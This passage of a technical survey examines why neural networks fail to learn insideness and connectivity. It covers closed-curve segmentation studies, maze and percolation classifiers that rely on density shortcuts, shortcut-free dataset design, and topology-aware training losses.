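The convolution sums H over a 3 by 3 window, and q is a large constant. The output gate O is close to 1 if any pixel in the window is already marked "outside", and close to 0 otherwise. Multiplying by tanh(C) then erases the marks on the curve.

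In the drawing above, the upper pixel of the notch has three border pixels in its window at the first step. Their values add up to 1.5, so with q = 100 the sigmoid receives 300 − 50 = 250 and the pixel gets a mark. The curve pixels next to the border also switch on, but the multiplication resets them to 0. At the second step, the mark reaches the lower pixel of the notch. At the third step, it reaches only the floor, which is part of the curve, so nothing changes and the process stops. The window around p never contains a mark, so the sigmoid there always receives −50 and p stays at 0.

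The published derivation gives tanh(1) as ½, but the correct value is about 0.76. The larger value only makes the marks stronger, and the method still works.

One 3 by 3 kernel is enough for an image of any size, because a larger image only needs more steps, always fewer than N². With q set to 100, the hand-set weights labelled every curve in the study's datasets correctly. This method also works for open curves, unlike the ray method.

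### The curves and the networks

Villalobos and colleagues first released the study in April 2020 as an MIT memo. They used three programs to draw curves, because no known procedure samples closed curves without some bias that a network could learn.

Polar curves join random points around a centre with straight lines. The points lie 3 to 14 pixels from the centre, and five versions of the dataset allow at most 4, 9, 14, 19 or 24 points. Spiral curves enclose a winding corridor, which the program extends with straight pieces of random length and thickness until no more fit. The program makes Digs curves by cutting one to ten slots of random width and depth into a rectangle.

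Each dataset has 95,000 images for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The main text gives the image size as 42 by 42 pixels throughout, although an appendix lists Polar at 32 by 32. In every test image, at least a quarter of the curve's pixels are in different places from those of any training curve. Each training set contains more than 100 million pixel labels.

The feedforward networks were:

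- a dilated network with nine layers, as many as the ray construction needs
- a plain convolutional network with the same layout but no dilation, which needed 25 layers
- a U-Net with one to three pooling steps
- a "ray" network, in which a kernel as wide as the image replaces the dilated layers

The recurrent networks were convolutional LSTMs with one or two layers. They started with the image border marked as outside, except for one two-layer version that started with no marks. Villalobos and colleagues trained several thousand networks with different settings on each dataset and reported the test score of the network with the best per-image accuracy on the validation images.

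### Networks that did not fit their own training curves

On the Polar curves, the dilated network, U-Net and the two-layer LSTM scored very close to 100% on new images. The ray network and the one-layer LSTM did much worse, and they scored no better on the training images than on new ones, so memorising the training images cannot explain their failure. Both designs have enough capacity, since the constructions supply weights that work for each, but gradient descent did not reach such weights.

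The comparison with the successful networks is odd because the ray network's wide kernel can compute exactly the same sum as the dilated layers. The spreading method needs only one LSTM layer, yet the smaller LSTM couldn't learn the training curves that the two-layer version learned. Villalobos and colleagues suggest that extra parameters may give gradient descent more paths to a low loss, but they leave the differences between architectures as an open question.

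Another possible reason, for the ray network, is that its wide kernel gathers information only along a row, whereas the dilated network's kernels also cover the rows above and below. The extra rows may let the dilated network recognise typical shapes in the training curves and label them correctly without learning to count crossings.

The study's test of DeepLabv3+, a leading segmentation network for photographs, belongs mostly with these failures. Villalobos and colleagues took a version pretrained on photographs and retrained its last layer on Polar and Spiral curves together. It labelled 36.58% of images from those two families entirely correctly, compared with 2.18% of Digs images. Because it made errors in nearly two-thirds of the images from its own training families, it had not learned those families either, though the researchers describe the result as a failure to generalise. When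 they trained the whole network from scratch, its per-image accuracy stayed at 0%.

DeepLabv3+ was also poorly suited to the task. It shrinks the image by a factor of 8 or 16 before enlarging it, which turns an image 42 pixels wide into a grid at most six cells wide. Most of its errors were at the borders of regions, where a line one pixel wide leaves no room for error. DEXTR, an interactive network that outlines an object after a user marks four of its extreme points, also failed on most curves, though the evidence is example images, not scores. Neither check shows what a large modern network designed for thin curves could learn.

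### Networks that learned one family and failed on the next

Five designs learned their training curves, and each scored 99% on new curves from the same family. Villalobos and colleagues then tested them on the other families. The table gives per-image accuracy in percent, where Polar is the version with up to 24 points.

| Network | Trained on Polar, tested on Spiral | Trained on Polar, tested on Digs | Trained on Spiral, tested on Polar | Trained on Spiral, tested on Digs | Trained on both, tested on Digs |
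|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilated | 18 | 16 | 4.6 | 0.88 | 8.7 |
| Plain convolutional | 24 | 18 | 3.1 | 0.69 | 11 |
| U-Net | 0.56 | 32 | 5.3 | 1.3 | 10 |
| Two-layer LSTM | 30 | 23 | 14 | 3.7 | 30 |
| Two-layer LSTM, no border marks | 31 | 58 | 56 | 14 | 28 |

The networks failed on new curves mainly because those curves differed from the ones they were trained on. Feedforward networks trained on spirals got only 3% to 5% of Polar curves right, even though Polar curves are much less convoluted. Difficulty was part of the problem within the Polar family, where networks trained on curves with few points failed on curves with more, while those trained on up to 24 points handled all five versions.

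Adding a second training family did not reliably help. After training on Polar and Spiral together, four of the five networks did worse on Digs than after training on Polar alone, and U-Net's accuracy fell from 32% to 10%. Only the two-layer LSTM with border marks improved, from 23% to 30%. The dilated network also lost accuracy on the two families it was trained on, dropping to 94% on Polar and 92% on Spiral, although it still labelled nearly all its training images correctly. Villalobos and colleagues tried to reduce this overfitting with weight decay, which penalises large weights, but it made no difference.

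The LSTM that started without border marks did better than the one that started with them in all four tests of transfer from one family to another, in some cases by a wide margin. This is also puzzling, because the marks should make the spreading method easier to learn. The LSTM without them may have found a different partial solution that happened to transfer better.

Villalobos and colleagues report no per-pixel accuracy for these tests, so the table doesn't show whether a network missed a few pixels in most images or mislabeled whole regions. Either way, the networks had not learned a general rule, since an exact rule would score 100% on every family.

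Villalobos and colleagues also examined individual units of the dilated network trained on both families, collecting the nine test images that produced the strongest response in each. Units in the second layer responded to local patterns, such as two parallel lines close together. Some in the sixth layer responded to larger patterns, such as the space at the centre of a spiral. This suggests that the network relied on typical features of its training curves, but it is weaker evidence than the test scores because the images that activate a unit most strongly do not show how later layers use its output.

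The LSTM was easier to interpret because its output at each step can be displayed as an image. The version trained on Polar and Spiral spread the "outside" label inwards from the image border, but it also spread the label from the curve in both directions. It had learned to expand a region but not to stop at the curve. A 3 by 3 window on a bare curve does not contain enough information to determine which side is outside, so a rule limited to that window inevitably marks some inside pixels as outside when it spreads from the curve.

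### Why small training images helped

During training, each repetition of a recurrent network acts as another layer. In these experiments, the loss compared the network's output with the correct labels only after the last repetition, so the training signal had to pass back through every repetition. Spreading a mark through a large, winding figure takes many repetitions, which make this kind of training unreliable and increase its memory use.

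Villalobos and colleagues therefore trained the networks on small images, where a mark has a shorter distance to travel, and ran them for longer on large images at test time. This works only if the network learns a local rule, because a local rule is the same at every image size.

The three existing families lose much of their variety when shrunk, so they wrote a fourth program called Random Walk. It starts at a random pixel, moves in a random permitted direction, backtracks from dead ends and continues until it returns to its starting point. They used seven image sizes, from 8 by 8 to 42 by 42, and trained with 5, 10, 20, 30 or 60 steps at each size. Besides the two-layer LSTM, they trained a simpler recurrent network with five kernels, found by searching for a design that succeeded.

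The LSTM did best after training on 18 by 18 images and the simpler network after training on 14 by 14. Both then labelled at least 80% of the 42 by 42 images entirely correctly in each of the Polar, Spiral and Digs families, none of which they had trained on. When the LSTM trained on 42 by 42 Random Walk images instead, it got less than 40% right on Spiral and Digs, so training on Random Walk curves was not enough by itself.

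A further test suggests that the number of steps is the main cause. With the training images kept at their best size, both networks generalised after training with few steps but not with many. The LSTM tolerated more steps than the simpler network.

Images can also be too small to teach a general rule. Excluding curves that touch the border, the study's lower bounds on the number of possible curves are only 13 for a 7 by 7 image and 213 for a 9 by 9 image. The true numbers are higher, but very small images still offer much less variety. The best training images are large enough to provide variety but small enough to keep the number of steps low.

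The LSTM trained on small images did learn to spread the outside region and stop at the curve. Its internal activity differed from the hand-built network's, so there is more than one way to carry out the method. A perfect copy of the method would score 100%, but the LSTM still made errors on up to a fifth of the images in some families. The best training sizes were picked by their results on these same three families, so the 80% figure is somewhat optimistic as a forecast for other kinds of curve.

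In another experiment, Villalobos and colleagues trained the networks on a single spreading step instead of a long chain of them, giving the correct result for each of the 64 relevant combinations of inputs. None of the LSTMs learned even this, but the simpler network learned it without error from about 40% of random starting weights. When it then ran repeatedly on whole images, it got more than 99% of them right in every family, after fewer than 1,000 training examples. The hard part for that network was learning the step from the final labels alone.

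Feedforward networks have no equivalent remedy, because a rule that one layer learns is not available to the others. For example, the ray method needs five summing layers for an 18-pixel image and six for a 42-pixel one, so a network trained at the smaller size would have no trained weights for the sixth layer.

Villalobos and colleagues report the small-image training only for recurrent networks. They leave open whether regularisation or an architectural assumption would lead a feedforward network to learn the ray method. It is also unclear whether Random Walk curves at full size would help feedforward networks, or why gradient descent tends to find solutions that depend on the family of training curves when a general solution fits the labels equally well.

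### Tests of insideness since 2021

Later work has mostly trained other kinds of network to give one answer per image, so it extends the question without repeating the experiment on segmentation networks. *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models* (2023) trains a recurrent convolutional network to classify whether two dots lie on the same object. The 340,000 training images are 150 by 150 pixels and show white outlines of natural shapes on black. The distances between the dots have the same distribution for both answers, so distance alone does not predict the answer. The study also fixes one dot and moves the other across the image to map the network's uncertainty at every position, which is closer to a test with pixel labels than a single answer is.

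*CurveBench* (Mohseni, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, on 756 hand-drawn images that each contain several closed curves. The model has to list which regions lie directly inside which others, and its answer counts as correct only if the whole structure is right. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in the study, got 71.1% of the easy images right and 28.7% of the hard ones, which include mazes and densely packed curves. Newer models have come out since.

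Some of these errors are miscounts of regions and have little to do with insideness. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the right number of regions for only 44.5% of the hard images. When the number was right, the containment structure it gave was also right about 64% of the time on hard images and 91% on easy ones.

Mohseni and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 210 of the easy images, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. Its accuracy on new easy images rose from 21.7% to 31.7%, but on the hard images it rose only from 7.9% to 9.0%, or five more of the 456 images. As with the segmentation networks, most of the improvement did not carry over to other kinds of curve. The comparison is loose, because the hard images also contain more curves and the training adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

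ConceptARC is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of example grids. Results on it distinguish between using the concept of inside and recognizing it in an image. *ConceptARC at Scale*, a November 2026 extension of the set, still includes "Inside and Outside" as a concept.

 The scores below come from the original puzzles, on which *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026) builds.

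*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 model solved 80% of the inside-outside grids when given them as text but only 16.7% when given them as images. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 66.7% as text and 6.7% as images. People, who saw only images, solved 68%. There were only 30 grids per concept. The models could also run Python code, so with text input they could have written a flood fill instead of determining insideness without code.

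## The case that networks learn statistical substitutes for connectivity

Most of the networks that learned one family of curves in the insideness study failed on the next family, so they had not learned insideness itself. They may have learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but isn't the property being tested. Shortcuts for connectivity are easy to find. For example, an image with more white pixels is more likely to have a white path across it, and two points are more likely to be connected if they are close together.

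Two studies identified the statistics their networks used in place of connectivity. Ringel and de Bem found maze networks that counted walls near the centre and ignored the starting point. Bayo, Honecker and Römer (2023), in *The percolating cluster is invisible to image recognition with deep learning*, found a network that relied almost entirely on the number of filled pixels to judge whether a cluster crossed an image.

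Both studies trained image classifiers, not segmentation networks. This kind of substitute is more useful for classification, because the number of filled pixels can predict a label for the whole image but can't distinguish one pixel from another in the same image.

### Random mazes at the critical density

Ringel and de Bem made their mazes by opening each cell of an L by L grid with a probability of about 0.593. The end is a 2 by 2 square at the centre, and the start is a 2 by 2 square at a random position. A maze is solvable if horizontal and vertical moves through open cells lead from the start to the end.

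They chose 0.593 because it is the percolation threshold, the density at which open cells in a very large grid first join into a cluster that crosses it. Below the threshold, the chance of a path between two points falls exponentially with the distance r between them. Above it, the chance levels off at a constant. At the threshold, the chance falls as r^(−5/24), so slowly that multiplying the distance by 32 only halves it. Distance alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether a path exists. According to Ringel and de Bem, this is also the only density at which the problem's typical difficulty grows with maze size.

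With the hand-set weights described earlier, each layer of the network carries out one step of breadth-first search, a form of flood fill that reaches cells in order of their path length from the start. The last part of the network checks whether the fill has reached the centre.

With d layers, the network classifies every unsolvable maze correctly, but it classifies a solvable one correctly only if the shortest path has at most d steps. The length of the longest winding corridors grows as L², so the number of layers needed in the worst case does too.

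Random mazes are usually much easier. At the threshold, the typical shortest path between points a distance r apart grows as about r^1.13. Ringel and de Bem estimate that about L^1.2 layers are enough for nearly all large mazes of width L. Doubling the width multiplies the number of layers by about 2.3, compared with 4 in the worst case.

### What the maze networks learned

The networks trained on 16 by 16 mazes had 16 layers, and those trained on 32 by 32 mazes had 32. Most random mazes are unsolvable, so the error rate was divided by the share of solvable mazes and then scaled to give a baseline of 50%.

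On the smaller mazes, three of seven runs that started from positive random weights reached an error of about 9%. These networks learned a version of breadth-first search in which the marks spread in a checkerboard pattern. Ringel and de Bem attribute the remaining error to this pattern, which sometimes misses the end square. The limited depth may also have contributed, because 16 layers can't carry a mark along a longer path. Starting from positive weights was a considerable hint, since the exact solution has no negative kernel weights.

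When the initial weights could also be negative, none of 14 training attempts, each with 500 passes through the data, brought the error below 44%. The weights showed that the whole improvement over the baseline came from one correlation: mazes with many walls near the centre are less likely to be solvable. This correlation exists because walls around the end square can cut it off from every possible start. But a network that uses only this correlation gives the same answer wherever the start is.

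On the 32 by 32 mazes, every run ended this way. Ringel and de Bem tried several kinds of initial weights (including positive ones), dataset sizes and learning rates. They call the result a neglect minimum, a setting of the weights that small changes cannot improve and at which the network ignores part of the input that the answer depends on.

To stop the networks from relying on the number of walls near the centre, the researchers built a second dataset in which the shape of a maze doesn't predict whether it is solvable. They generated each maze, tried many starting points in it, and kept five from which it was solvable and five from which it was not. They discarded mazes that were unsolvable from every start. Each remaining maze therefore appears equally often with both labels.

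At both sizes, the error rose to 50%. The activations in the last layer now hardly depended on the starting point and only weakly on the maze, a state Ringel and de Bem call a total neglect minimum. The networks also did not learn the clues involving the start that remained in the new dataset. One such clue is that, within a given maze, starts close to the centre are more likely to be connected to it.

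### The wall of noise

Ringel and de Bem explain this failure by splitting the last layer's activations into two parts:

$$H_n = \alpha A(H_0, I) + \beta B(I)$$

H₀ is the image that marks the starting point, and I is the maze. Part A, with size α, depends on both images, while part B, with size β, depends only on the maze. When α and β are small, the loss changes by an amount proportional to β² − α. A, which carries information about the start, lowers the loss. B raises it because, in the second dataset, B is unrelated to the label and acts as noise.

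Information about the start has to pass through every layer to affect the output, whereas the maze is fed in again at each layer. If activations influence each other over a typical distance χ, Ringel and de Bem expect α to scale as e^(−L/χ) and β as e^(−1/χ). For a 16 by 16 maze with χ = 1, and ignoring constant factors, α is about one ten-millionth and β² is about 0.14. Strengthening the connections between layers therefore adds far more noise than useful information at first. Gradient descent returns to the state in which the network ignores both, even though a much better solution exists further away.

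They call this obstacle a "wall of noise" and leave a general proof to future work. To check the argument numerically, they followed 100 paths through weight space from the total neglect minimum to the checkerboard solution by way of a random point. Near the minimum, α never exceeded about 10⁻¹³ times β². The sample is small, but the argument also fits the training results, because the obstacle gets worse as L grows and the larger mazes were the ones no run solved.

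Even a network that has learned the search can fail on unusual mazes. In the hand-set solution, an unmarked open cell outputs up to about 0.02 instead of exactly zero, and every cell receives this signal from itself and its four neighbours. The signal stays this small as long as λ, which sets the overall strength of the weights, is at least 9.727. If λ is slightly lower, the signals in a large open room can reinforce one another until a mark appears there on its own. The mark then spreads through the whole cluster, and if that cluster contains the centre, the network classifies an unsolvable maze as solvable.

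Ringel and de Bem calculated that the density of these false marks is proportional to

$$e^{-1.7/(9.727 - \lambda)}$$

Halving the shortfall in λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the mazes that the network misclassifies about 5,000 times rarer. These mazes are rare because they must contain large open rooms, which seldom occur in random mazes. A network with a slightly faulty rule can therefore classify every maze in a test set correctly and still fail, with high confidence, on a maze with one larger room.

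### Percolation and density

In site percolation, a standard model in physics, each cell of a grid is filled independently with the same probability. The clusters are the connected components of filled cells under 4-adjacency. The grid percolates, or spans, if one cluster connects the top to the bottom or the left side to the right. On an infinite grid, whether a spanning cluster exists depends only on the fill probability. One exists above a threshold of about 0.5927 but not below it.

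The density of a finite image does not determine whether its filled pixels span it. A single line of 100 filled pixels spans a 100 by 100 image at a density of 1%, while an image filled except for one row and one column does not span, although its density is 98%. Random images of this size change from mostly non-spanning to mostly spanning at a density of around 58.5%.

Bayo and colleagues first asked whether a convolutional network recognises the spanning cluster in *Machine learning the 2D percolation model* (2021). For the 2023 study, they generated 10,000 images of 100 by 100 pixels at each of 31 densities from 0.1 to 0.9, most of them close to the threshold. Every image at a given density had exactly the same number of filled pixels. They used a ResNet18 pretrained on photographs and repeated the training ten times.

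When the task was to classify images by density, the network picked the correct one of the 31 densities 99.3% of the time, although neighbouring densities near the threshold differ by only 50 of the 10,000 pixels.

Bayo and colleagues then trained the network to classify images as spanning or non-spanning. Its accuracy was 92.7% on held-out images from the training data and 92.6% on a separate test set of 31,000. A rule that uses only density does just as well. If the rule answers "non-spanning" up to a density of 0.585 and "spanning" above it, it misclassifies 873 images below 0.585, 482 at 0.585 and 925 above. Bayo, Çivitcioğlu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine learning of phases and structures for model systems in physics* that this adds up to 2,280 errors. The network made 2,282.5 errors on average.

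The counts at each density show that the network and the rule mostly got the same images wrong, so their equal totals are unlikely to be a coincidence. At the four densities from 0.56 to 0.575, 492 of the 4,000 test images span, and the network missed 485 of them. At the four from 0.59 to 0.605, 864 images do not span, and the network classified 746 of them as spanning.

A stricter test compares spanning and non-spanning images that have the same density. If the network used only density, it would classify images as spanning equally often in both groups.

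| Density | Spanning images | "Spanning" answers among them | Non-spanning images | "Spanning" answers among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.575 | 230 | 2.8% | 770 | 1.7% |
| 0.58 | 354 | 14% | 646 | 8.6% |
| 0.585 | 482 | 45% | 518 | 35% |
| 0.59 | 620 | 83% | 380 | 73% |
| 0.595 | 768 | 96% | 232 | 94% |

Raising the density from 0.58 to 0.59 increases the share of "spanning" answers by far more than the presence of a spanning cluster does. At a fixed density, a spanning cluster raises that share by at most about ten percentage points, so the network learned a little more than density. Bayo and colleagues measured the correlation between the network's answers and the truth at each density, and it never rose above about 0.12, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

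ResNet18 showed the same pattern when trained to estimate the correlation length, which measures how far apart two pixels in the same cluster typically are. This length varies a lot between images of the same density. The training images had only nine densities, in steps of 0.1. In Bayo's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Phase determination by Deep Learning for disordered systems*, the network's estimates for new images at density 0.56 varied much less than the true lengths. The estimates averaged 3.48, almost exactly midway between the network's average estimates for densities 0.5 and 0.6. The network seems to have identified the density and interpolated.

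Larger images can make the problem harder to notice. In one run in the thesis, the network classified 96.4% of 200 by 200 images correctly. But density also predicts spanning better in larger images, because the change from non-spanning to spanning is sharper. On an infinite grid, a rule based on density alone would be right at every density except the threshold itself.

Bayo and colleagues also suggest why this problem did not appear in earlier studies of other physical systems. In the Ising model of a magnet, for instance, each site points up or down, and the majority direction is enough to identify the phase, so a network can identify it just by counting.

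### Added lines and firebreaks

Bayo and colleagues also built three test sets in which they controlled whether a spanning cluster exists. In the first, they drew a straight line of filled pixels from top to bottom. In the second, the line followed a random walk from top to bottom, so every image in both sets spans. In the third, they cleared a horizontal and a vertical "firebreak" of empty pixels, so no image spans. In all three sets, they added or removed pixels elsewhere to keep the density the same.

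The article and the thesis both describe the outcome as complete misclassification, but the thesis's counts are less one-sided. Each set has 25,000 altered images at densities from 0.5 to 0.7.

| Test set | Correct answer | Images the network called spanning |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | Spanning | 16,688 (67%) |
| Random walk | Spanning | 16,797 (67%) |
| Firebreaks | Non-spanning | 17,021 (68%) |

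The network correctly classified two-thirds of the images with an added line, but density alone would produce a similar result. At the same densities, it would classify about 16,300 of 25,000 ordinary images, or 65%, as spanning. Adding a line that guarantees a connection therefore left its answers almost unchanged, as did adding a firebreak that rules one out.

The network even answered "spanning" slightly more often for images with firebreaks than for those with lines. This may be because the pixels removed for a firebreak are added back elsewhere, which makes the rest of the image about 2% denser. The result still shows that the network did not detect a break across the whole image, but the test changes the local texture as well as the connection.

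### Training at a single density

Removing density as a clue did not help the network learn connectivity, which suggests that density is not the only obstacle. Bayo trained ResNet18 on 30,000 images that all had a density of 0.585, and its best accuracy on held-out images was 54.3%. On a test set of 3,000 images, it was wrong 47% of the time. Always answering "non-spanning" would have given the same error rate, because 1,584 of the images do not span. Changing the learning rate or the optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) never raised the accuracy above 55%.

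Ringel and de Bem got much the same result when they made maze shape uninformative. In both studies, the networks without the shortcut answered almost at random. Shortcuts therefore explain how these networks scored well without detecting connections, but not why they failed to learn connectivity when no shortcut was available. That failure must have another cause, such as the difficulty of training or a limit of the architecture.

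The single-density experiment also used only one architecture and about a tenth as many images as the main experiment. It can't show that convolutional networks in general are unable to detect spanning clusters. Alvez, Camagna and colleagues have since trained some that detect them near the threshold (*Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation*, 2026).

### Local kernels as the cause

Bayo and colleagues believe the root cause is that convolution is local, since each kernel in ResNet18 covers only a few neighbouring sites, while a spanning cluster is a global property. They repeated this explanation in their 2024 review. They mention dilated kernels as a possible remedy but did not test them.

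The theoretical receptive field of ResNet18 can be worked out from its standard design. A kernel k pixels wide adds k − 1 times the spacing between grid positions in the original image, and each halving of the grid doubles that spacing. For a 100 by 100 image, the calculation gives:

| Stage | Width of the grid | Width of the receptive field |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution (7 by 7) | 50 | 7 |
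| Pooling (3 by 3) | 25 | 11 |
| Four 3 by 3 convolutions | 25 | 43 |
| Four more | 13 | 99 |
| Four more | 7 | 211 |
| Last four | 4 | 435 |

A unit in the corner needs a receptive field 199 pixels wide to cover a 100-pixel-wide image. Every unit has one by the end of the third group of convolutions. After the last group, the receptive fields would be wide enough even for the 200 by 200 images, which need 399 pixels. The final layer then combines all the positions of the 4 by 4 grid, so every pixel can affect the answer even though each kernel is local.

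A weaker version of the explanation may still be right. Flood fill needs at least 99 steps to cross a 100-pixel-wide image, and ResNet18 has only 17 convolutional layers. Sixteen of them work on a grid at most 25 positions wide, where each position represents a block of at least 4 by 4 pixels. To detect a spanning cluster, the network would need a block-by-block record of connections like the one described earlier. Computing that record may be too hard for this architecture, or training may not find a way to do it. The experiments of Bayo and colleagues do not distinguish between these possibilities.

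### Building a dataset without the clues

Density is the easiest clue to remove. Every image in a dataset can have the same number of filled pixels, and half of the images can be connected and half disconnected. If several densities are needed, connected and disconnected images can be balanced at each density.

Restricting the range of densities only partly controls for density. Alvez and colleagues used only densities at which an image has between about a 10% and a 90% chance of spanning, which removes the trivial cases. Density still helps predict whether an image spans within that range. If the chances of spanning are spread evenly between 10% and 90% across the images, a rule based on density alone classifies about 70% of them correctly, so the baseline for a network's accuracy is 70% rather than 50%.

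Giving connected and disconnected images equal density doesn't rule out a statistical substitute, because other local statistics can still differ. *Interpretable correlator Transformer for image-like quantum matter data* (2024) describes a network that compares all parts of an image with one another. Half of its training images, each 16 by 16 pixels, contained a single path from one edge to the opposite one. The disconnected half were made by randomly shuffling the pixels of such images, which preserves density but can change other local statistics. The network reached 99.3% accuracy, which the paper presents as evidence that it detects non-local structure.

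But shuffling also destroys the local structure. A straight path of 16 pixels has 15 pairs of neighbouring filled pixels, while 16 pixels scattered at random over the grid have fewer than two on average. Counting neighbouring pairs would therefore separate such images almost perfectly without following any path.

A better method is to make images in pairs that differ only in where a gap is. In these two drawings, the question is whether a path joins A to B:

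```
connected      disconnected
.........      .........
A#######B      A###.###B
.........      .........
.........      .........
####.####      #########
.........      .........
```

Both drawings have the same number of filled pixels and the same distance from A to B. The gap has the same surroundings in both, so every 3 by 3 pattern also appears equally often. A rule that uses only these quantities has to give both drawings the same answer, so it scores exactly 50% on such pairs. Minsky and Papert's drawings of three long lines work the same way.

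A dataset of only straight lines would have a new shortcut, since the network could check A's row for a gap. The lines need to wind, branch and pass close to each other, and the gap should appear at many places along them.

When a generator places the two marked points at random, the distance between them must be controlled separately. Several experiments described earlier match the distances for connected and disconnected images. Ringel and de Bem also fixed the start L/2 from the centre, but only when testing small changes to their hand-set weights, not when training networks. Their dataset with five solvable and five unsolvable starts per maze would be harder to exploit if all ten starts were equally far from the centre. Even then, the cells around the start would give some information, since a start walled in on all sides can't lead anywhere.

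Distance can also substitute for connectivity in pixel labeling. A segmentation network that has to mark every pixel connected to a given starting pixel can do fairly well by marking filled pixels close to the start. Comparing connected and unconnected pixels at the same distance removes this advantage.

Path length is harder to balance, because only connected points have a path between them. But connected and disconnected images can have routes of the same length before any gap is made. The paired drawings do this automatically, since the disconnected image contains the same route with one pixel missing.

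The connected images also need enough long paths. A network that can follow a path for only 16 steps will classify longer ones as disconnected, but its average score can still be high if most paths are short. In random mazes at the threshold, once paths are longer than is typical for the distance between their endpoints, doubling the length roughly halves the share of connected mazes with paths at least that long. A generator can instead produce equal numbers of paths at each length, as Linsley and colleagues did with their three Pathfinder datasets. Scoring each length separately then shows how long a path the network can follow.

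Before training a large network, it also helps to test a simple classifier that receives only the density, the distance between the points and the counts of small local patterns. If this classifier scores above 50% on balanced data, the dataset still contains a shortcut. A score of 50% rules out only the shortcuts that this classifier could learn from those features, so the network still needs to be tested on images from a different generator.

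## The case that pixel-wise training gives too little reason to learn connectivity

In the maze and percolation experiments, each label depended on whether a connection existed. But most segmentation networks in practical use learn from labels that record only whether each pixel belongs to a vessel or a road. A break in a predicted vessel mislabels very few pixels, so it adds almost nothing to the training loss. According to this explanation, networks break thin structures because training barely penalises the breaks.

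In a 512 by 512 image, for example, a three-pixel gap makes only 0.001% of the pixels wrong, but it can split one connected component into two.

### What cross-entropy and Dice measure

Segmentation networks usually train on cross-entropy, Dice or the sum of the two. Cross-entropy is the loss described earlier, based on the probability p that the network gives to the correct class at each pixel. Averaged over N pixels, it is

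$$L_{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \ln p_i$$

Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 at the three gap pixels and 0.99 everywhere else. The gap contributes only about 0.1% of the loss. The loss gradient is 60 times as large for the score of a gap pixel as for that of an ordinary pixel, but there are about 87,000 ordinary pixels for each gap pixel.

The Dice score measures the overlap between the predicted vessel pixels P and the true ones G:

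$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|P \cap G|}{|P| + |G|}$$

For training, the network's probabilities replace the zeros and ones in P, and the loss is 1 minus the score. Dice ignores background that the network labels correctly, so thin structures count for more than they do in cross-entropy. But a gap still barely lowers the score. If the true vessels cover 10,000 pixels and the prediction misses only the three in the gap, the score is 0.99985.

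Neither loss separates a harmful error from a harmless one. In these two drawings, `#` is a vessel pixel that the network found, `x` is one that it missed, and `.` is background:

```
shaved edge    gap
.........      .........
.##xxx##.      .###x###.
.#######.      .###x###.
.#######.      .###x###.
.........      .........
```

Both predictions miss 3 of the 21 vessel pixels, so both have a Dice score of 0.923. If the network gives the missed pixels the same probabilities in both drawings, cross-entropy is the same too. But only the second prediction cuts the vessel in two. *clDice* (Shit, Paetzold and colleagues, 2020) points out that Dice and cross-entropy can guarantee the right topology only if every pixel is correct.

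When the image is unclear, a pixel-wise loss can even favour a break. Suppose a blurred patch hides a short stretch of a vessel, which is equally likely to run through any of three rows of pixels. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the network gives the pixels in each row a probability of one third. At the usual threshold of 0.5, none of those pixels is labelled as vessel, so the output has a gap even though the vessel certainly continues.

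In a clear image, pixel-wise losses don't conflict with connectivity, since filling a gap always improves both cross-entropy and Dice. A network that labelled every pixel correctly would also get every connection right. The explanation therefore concerns why so many of the errors that remain after training break connections.

### How topology losses find the important pixels

A topology loss penalises wrong connections, breaks or holes, and is usually added to a pixel-wise loss. *Maximin affinity learning of image segmentation* (Turaga, Briggman and colleagues, 2009) introduced an early example for tracing neurons in electron microscope images. The network gives each pair of neighbouring pixels an affinity, which is high if the two probably belong to the same neuron. A separate program then removes every link below a threshold and treats the remaining connected components as neurons, so a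 single wrong link can merge two neurons.

To find the links that matter, the training program looks at pairs of pixels that may be far apart. For each path between pixels i and j, it takes the weakest link, and then it chooses the path whose weakest link is strongest:

$$A^*_{ij} = \max_{\text{paths } P}\ \min_{(k,l) \in P} A_{kl}$$

Suppose two routes join pixels A and B, one with affinities of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 and the other with 0.7, 0.6 and 0.8. The weakest links are 0.3 and 0.6, so the maximin affinity is the larger of these, 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, A and B are connected. Training raises the affinity of the 0.6 link if A and B belong to the same neuron, and lowers it if the link wrongly joins two different neurons.

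This gives critical links much more weight. In a row of 200 pixels with one weak link in the middle, 10,000 of the 19,900 pairs of pixels depend on that link, whereas ordinary training counts it once among 199 links. Two pixels are connected after thresholding exactly when their maximin affinity exceeds the threshold, so if every pair is on the correct side of the threshold, the whole segmentation is correct.

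*Persistent homology* is a way of tracking components and holes as a threshold changes. Hu and colleagues turned it into a training loss in 2019. A row of seven pixels from a single unbroken vessel shows how it works. The network gives them these vessel probabilities:

```
0.9   0.8   0.7   0.3   0.6   0.8   0.95
```

The threshold starts at 1 and falls. At 0.95 the pixel on the right appears as the first component, and at 0.9 the pixel on the left appears as the second. Both grow inwards until the middle pixel connects them at 0.3, where by convention the component that appeared later ends. The method records that component's birth at 0.9 and its death at 0.3.

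The true vessel has only one component, so this extra one has no counterpart. The loss treats it as noise and penalizes its squared distance from the nearest point where birth and death have the same threshold. That threshold is 0.6, so the penalty is 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18. Gradient descent raises the middle pixel, which closes the gap. It also lowers the left-hand pixel, but the cross-entropy term opposes this. If the middle pixel had a probability of 0.1, the penalty would be 0.32, so a deeper gap gets a larger penalty. A plain count of components would be the same in both cases and would provide no gradient.

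Similarly, a hole is born when a ring closes around it and dies when it fills in. Hu and colleagues focused on these loops and trained on patches of 65 by 65 pixels, because larger patches make the calculation slow and the matching error-prone. They put a frame around each patch so that lines running off its edge formed loops with the frame.

When this loss is zero, the prediction has the same Betti numbers as the ground truth, but its features may be in different places. For example, a prediction can miss one vessel, include a false one elsewhere, and still have the right count.

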